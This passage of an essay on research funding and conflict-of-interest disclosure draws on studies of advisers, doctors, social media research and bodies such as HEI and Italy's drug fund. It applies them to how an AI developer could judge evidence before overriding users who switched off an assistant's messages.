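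Disclosure worked better in some experiments. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put the client first. Other researchers found that disclosure helped when advisers could build reputations or when listeners could punish bad advice.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying too easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the right answer fell within a narrow range but often gave a number outside it, and the listeners later found out. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually believes in it, and the patient may never learn whether another drug would have worked better. Advisers' concern for their reputations doesn't always prevent bias either.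 *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found little bias among advisers with reputations to protect until disclosure was introduced, after which they gave biased advice that was hard to detect.

A developer's analysts are more like the doctor than the liar in the experiment, because they may sincerely think that users like the messages. There will also be no announcement of the correct answer afterwards, as there was for the value of the jar at the end of each round. The experiments that favour disclosure are therefore a weak guide to what would happen if the developer simply declared its interest.

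### How doctors read a funding statement

Doctors who read about a trial don't meet its sponsor in person, so they should find it easier to discount the result. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether they discount it in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 internists read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied what each summary said about funding, along with aspects of the trial's quality such as size, blinding and dropout rate.

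The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but whatever the trial's quality, they had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug if industry had funded it. They trusted trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health most, as NEJM Clinician reports. The researchers worried that doctors had discounted even large, well-designed trials, and argued that rigour should matter more than funding (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

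Some discount is reasonable, because a summary of one excellent trial doesn't reveal a weak choice of comparison or another trial that the company never published. The difficulty is knowing how large the discount should be. Suppose that 50 of 100 new drugs work, and that each drug gets one trial:

| Who runs the trials | Favourable trials of the 50 drugs that work | Favourable trials of the 50 that don't | Chance that a drug with a favourable trial works |
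|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| The manufacturers | 45 | 30 | 60% |

A doctor who learns that a manufacturer paid for a trial knows which row to use. But the doctor would also need the numbers in that row to get from 80% to 60%, and no funding statement includes them.

Doctors may not discount industry-funded research unless something prompts them to. The internists knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a fictitious trial without revealing the study's purpose. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.6 out of 10, and the others at 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when asked afterwards, the psychiatrists strongly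 agreed that companies can influence results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence that these disclosures greatly changed the doctors' confidence in the abstracts.

Patients seem to react much as the psychiatrists did. Sah and colleagues ran an experiment with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, some of whom received a letter about their doctor's financial ties before an appointment. Of those who got the letter, 57% knew about the ties, but the group as a whole trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did. They may have had good reason to, or may have found it too much trouble to look for another doctor.

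### Ties that readers never see

Readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from, or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties within the three to five years for which the journals required disclosure.

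They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

The most common tie in these figures was past collaboration, so they don't mean that technology companies paid for half the research. Someone who had written a single paper with a Microsoft employee would count, even if the new article was about Facebook. But the search missed a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those academics.

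Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years. Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had academic editors, and none of the published articles disclosed the editors' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, but this assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names.

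Industry ties were also more common in some topics than in others. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines, and rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. The first topic draws attention to users' choices and the second to the product. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health and political behaviour.

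Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported researchers whose interests already suited the companies. They also didn't compare the articles' conclusions, so they haven't measured a funding effect.

Their own declaration shows how specific a disclosure can be. It mentions a $50,000 Meta grant to a project that one author worked on, although he received none of the money, and conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

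### When everyone knows who paid

If the assistant's developer announces that users are glad to get messages they switched off, readers already know that the developer ran and funded the study. They would learn more from a disclosure of how much the messages earn, whether the analysts' bonuses depend on usage, and who chose the measure of success. For example, the developer might state that people who get the messages renew more often, that this brings in $30 million a year, and that the team responsible for the messages wrote the survey.

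Readers could then see how large the stake was and where it entered the study. They still wouldn't know how much it had changed the result, and they might be unable to ignore the result. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a number that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone was trying to push their answer up or down had no significant effect on how much the number influenced them. Similarly, a reader who sees "85% of users are glad" may remember the 85% even if a footnote fully discloses the conflict of interest.

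Loewenstein and colleagues found that people used a disclosure properly when they received conflicted and independent advice together, both were clearly labelled, and the bias was easy to see. Readers of a developer's study of its own users would need an independent study to compare it with, and usually there isn't one.

Disclosure also works better for advice than for overriding a user's choice. Someone who distrusts advice can ignore it, but a user who switched off the messages has already refused them, and the developer is deciding whether to honour that refusal. Krimsky imagines a judge who discloses that he part-owns the private prison to which he is about to send a defendant. Nobody would think the disclosure made the sentence fair, and they would want another judge.

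### Keeping the payer away from the decisions

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American research body founded in 1980, tries to act as a kind of outside judge on air pollution. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the US Environmental Protection Agency and about 20 makers of vehicles and engines as sponsors of its research programme. The agency regulates exhaust from the companies' products, so it and the companies often have opposing interests.

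The sponsors provide the money, but a research committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. A separate review committee assesses each finished study, and HEI publishes the assessment with the results. In 2025 the members of both committees worked at universities, and nobody sat on both.

The best-known test of this arrangement was HEI's review of two studies that had linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The studies had provided the scientific basis for American pollution standards set in 1997, and industry groups and lawmakers questioned their reliability. HEI had a new team reanalyse the data while protecting participants' privacy, and in 2000 the team confirmed the original findings. Some of HEI's funders were probably unhappy with that result. A recent HEI study also found that national vehicle emission rules had probably helped to reduce harm to newborns.

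An institute's annual report tends to emphasize its successes. There doesn't seem to be a systematic comparison of HEI's studies with others on the same questions, so it's unclear how much the arrangement reduces the funding effect. But the reanalysis shows that a body that takes industry money can reach and publish a conclusion that much of the industry had disputed.

Since 2003, Italian law has required drug companies to pay 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors into a fund run by the Italian Medicines Agency. Part of the fund pays for research that companies have little reason to do, such as studies of rare diseases and direct comparisons of treatments. The agency sets the topics, and experts assess researchers' proposals.

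One trial supported by the fund, Short-HER, compared nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab with the usual year of treatment in more than 1,200 patients. A manufacturer would be very unlikely to pay for research into whether patients could take less of its drug. The trial failed to show that the shorter course was as good, though it caused less heart damage. That result was acceptable to the manufacturer, but the company could not have stopped the trial from being run.

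As with HEI, it is hard to say how much the Italian programme has changed the evidence as a whole. Calls for proposals have been irregular, and companies still fund most drug trials. The state also has its own interest, because it pays for most of the drugs and would save money if cheaper or shorter treatments worked equally well. This interest usefully opposes the companies' interest, but the agency still isn't neutral.

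### Refusing industry-funded work

Some journals go further and reject research because of who paid for it. *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering studies funded by tobacco companies in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several of its sister journals followed in 2013. Ten years earlier, the *BMJ* had published a partly industry-funded study of second-hand smoke, and its editor had defended the decision by arguing that a ban would be anti-scientific.

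The editor's earlier argument has some force. A ban excludes good studies along with bad ones and gives researchers a reason to hide their funding. It can also leave too few people to do the work. Krimsky describes how, in 1996, the *New England Journal of Medicine* barred anyone with a financial interest in a relevant company from writing its reviews and editorials, because such articles depend heavily on the writer's judgement. In 2002 the journal relaxed the rule to let reviewers accept up to $10,000 a year from each company, saying that the pool of eligible experts was small and shrinking.

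The tobacco bans are easier to defend than a general ban. Tobacco companies had a long record of deception, and scientists can study smoke without their help. AI developers hold most of the data on how people use assistants, and some of the most worrying findings about those assistants have come from the developers' own staff. Experienced researchers without industry ties might also be hard to find. In the social media research, authors with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always had an industry tie. A rule excluding everyone with such ties would remove much of the evidence that critics of the developers would want to use.

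A narrower rule would let people with a conflict do research but keep them from deciding what the research as a whole shows. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s original rule worked this way, since it never applied to reports of new studies.

### What a developer could do

A developer could apply the same idea to evidence about its users. These four arrangements would remove different decisions from the people who gain from the answer:

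| Arrangement | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers whose pay, budget and promotion don't depend on usage or revenue | They know less about the product and take longer | They still own shares, or the developer closes the group |
| An outside panel that chooses the questions | Delay, and some badly informed questions | The developer appoints sympathetic members |
| A fund that several developers pay into | Money, and the risk of exposing secrets to rivals | The developers all want the same answer |
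| Product teams that don't judge the evidence for an override | The best-informed people have no vote | They still choose what evidence the judges see |

Changing how researchers are paid is the simplest step to start with, but it isn't enough. In the experiments on company valuations, agents on a fixed fee still favored their clients. At a young AI company, employees may also own shares worth far more than any bonus. It would help if the research group reported to someone who wasn't responsible for growth, and if the company had to explain publicly why it was closing the group.

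A product team will naturally ask whether people like the messages. An outside panel could make more difference because it could instead ask whether the people who switched them off want any.

The panel's researchers would also need a contract that gave the developer no veto over publication. Krimsky recounts how Betty Dong, at the University of California, San Francisco, found that a company's brand-name drug was equivalent to a generic version. The company had paid for the study and had a contractual right to control publication. Dong withdrew the paper under threat of a lawsuit, shortly before it was due to appear in a leading medical journal.

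A pooled fund prevents any one developer from choosing its own researchers, but competition between developers won't remove a bias they share. Makers of rival antipsychotics want opposite results from the same trial, while makers of rival AI assistants would probably all like to find that people welcome an assistant that takes the initiative. HEI has a regulator among its sponsors, and a fund for research on AI users would need a comparable partner, such as a consumer protection agency.

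The fund could still practise industrial selection unintentionally. If it favoured applicants who had worked with developers' data before, it would mostly support people whom a developer once chose, and so preserve the developers' preferences. One remedy is to have reviewers reject the unsound proposals and then draw lots among the rest. Some excellent proposals would lose to adequate ones, but neither the developers nor the academics they favour could steer the outcome.

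Recusal matters most for overrides. The team that built the messages could present its evidence, answer questions and correct factual mistakes, then leave the decision to people who don't benefit from it. Those people should be able to ask for tests that the team didn't mention, because otherwise they would see only the evidence the team chose to present. Until they approve the override, the messages would stay off for users who had turned them off.

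This would sometimes make users worse off. Suppose 1,000 people switch off the messages, and 600 of them would have been glad to keep getting some. If the decision takes six months, those 600 go without for that long. But any of them can switch the messages back on in a few seconds, whereas an override would leave the other 400 with no way to switch them off.
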